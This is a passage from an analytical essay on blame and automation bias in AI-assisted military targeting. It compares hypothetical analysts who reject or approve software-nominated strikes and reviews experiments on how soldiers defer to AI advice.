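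Fair reviewers would also ask what would have happened if she had approved the target. A planner might still have dropped it because of nearby civilians, or the missile might have missed. Most people in mourning probably wouldn't start with that question, and they may assume that approval would have saved the soldiers.

### An approved house

Now suppose the software nominates a house because a militant's phone has connected to the network from there every night for a week. Ellis, another analyst, has ten minutes to review the nomination. He finds nothing that contradicts it and approves it. The militant had sold the phone, and the strike kills a couple and their four children.

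The people who made the mistake may not realise it, even though the neighbours know at once. Video from the air shows a destroyed house, and if the phone stops connecting, analysts may take that as confirmation that the militant is dead. Unless somebody reports the deaths and the military matches the report to this strike, it will record the strike as a success. The system's developers might even use the case as an example of a correct nomination.

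If a reporter or aid group does establish who lived there, investigators will find Ellis's approval alongside those of a lawyer, a planner and a commander. Each relied partly on the others, and all relied on the software. Together they may still receive a great deal of blame, since observers can hold several parties fully responsible. But Ellis, unlike Dunn, can point to a procedure he followed and to senior people who agreed with him.

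This could change if the strike becomes an international scandal. Investigators may then look for the first person who could have stopped it, and that was Ellis. He would have to explain how he used his ten minutes. The software's initial mistake would not excuse him, because his job was to find it.

The two files aren't enough to determine which analyst would fare worse overall. Dunn's error is easier to attribute to one person once someone looks for it. Ellis's error did more harm to people who were no threat and carries the greater legal risk, but it may stay hidden for longer.

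### What analysts expect

No published survey covers the blame that target analysts anticipate, so the evidence for this step is indirect. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* describes a fairly close parallel, an experiment at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in which cadets acting as drone operators made decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

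This fits the idea that people see the machine as sharing responsibility. But people who feel less responsible don't necessarily expect less blame, because they can believe the software was at fault and still expect a superior to blame them. The conservative AI also reduced people's sense of responsibility, so the effect doesn't depend on advice to attack.

Analysts can also learn from what happened to others. One who remembers that nobody was punished over the Kabul strike may conclude that approving a bad target is fairly safe. News coverage could encourage this view, as when Erfan (2026) summarised Bloomberg's reporting on Minab under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. But the same coverage, with its months of reports about overconfident staff, could instead make an analyst more afraid of approving a strike on another school than of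 missing a commander.

Analysts in the same command may also hold both expectations. A new analyst who has only seen her section praised for speed could expect trouble for rejecting a target, while a colleague who helped investigate a wrongful strike expects trouble for approving one. The argument holds only if the fear of rejecting is more common or stronger, and nothing published establishes that.

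### Whether soldiers approve what the machine proposes

The largest study on this question suggests the opposite. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, particularly when many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information about the target. Shereshevsky reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

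This study provides the strongest objection to the claim that analysts approve nominations they doubt. The participants were soldiers, the system closely resembled a real one, and the sample was large. Its results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions.

But the experiments compared two sources of information and didn't vary the consequences of rejecting a target. Soldiers might distrust software and still approve its nominations when a superior is counting rejections. Fear of blame may also explain some of the participants' reluctance to rely on software. If many civilians could die, "the computer told me" might seem a worse defence than "an intelligence officer told me". The participants would then have been anticipating blame for a wrongful strike, not for a missed target.

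Kahn and colleagues also found little blind deference. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials.

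That last figure probably exaggerates how often the cadets overrode the AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in 44% of trials, which would give about 520 easier trials with advice. The calculation used 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a right answer after the AI gave the same one would then count as having rejected correct advice. The low rate of switching to wrong answers doesn't have this problem, although it roughly doubles, to about 8%, if only trials with wrong advice are counted.

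Other experiments found more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images with a robot's advice, and concluded that participants trusted the robot too much. The Belgian cadets' decisions in morally difficult situations also shifted with the AI's advice. By contrast, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes simulations in which the AI's input made no detectable difference.

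None of these experiments tested whether the prospect of blame changes what people do with the advice. The best evidence that it does is still that auditors relied more on an aid when a lawsuit was likely, and those auditors believed that relying on it would help them in court. For the same to happen with target analysts, they would have to believe that relying on the algorithm would help them with their superiors.

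An analyst might also defer without fearing blame. The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. When the Pentagon certifies a system and funds it permanently, analysts may infer that it is well tested and approve more of its nominations because they believe it is right.
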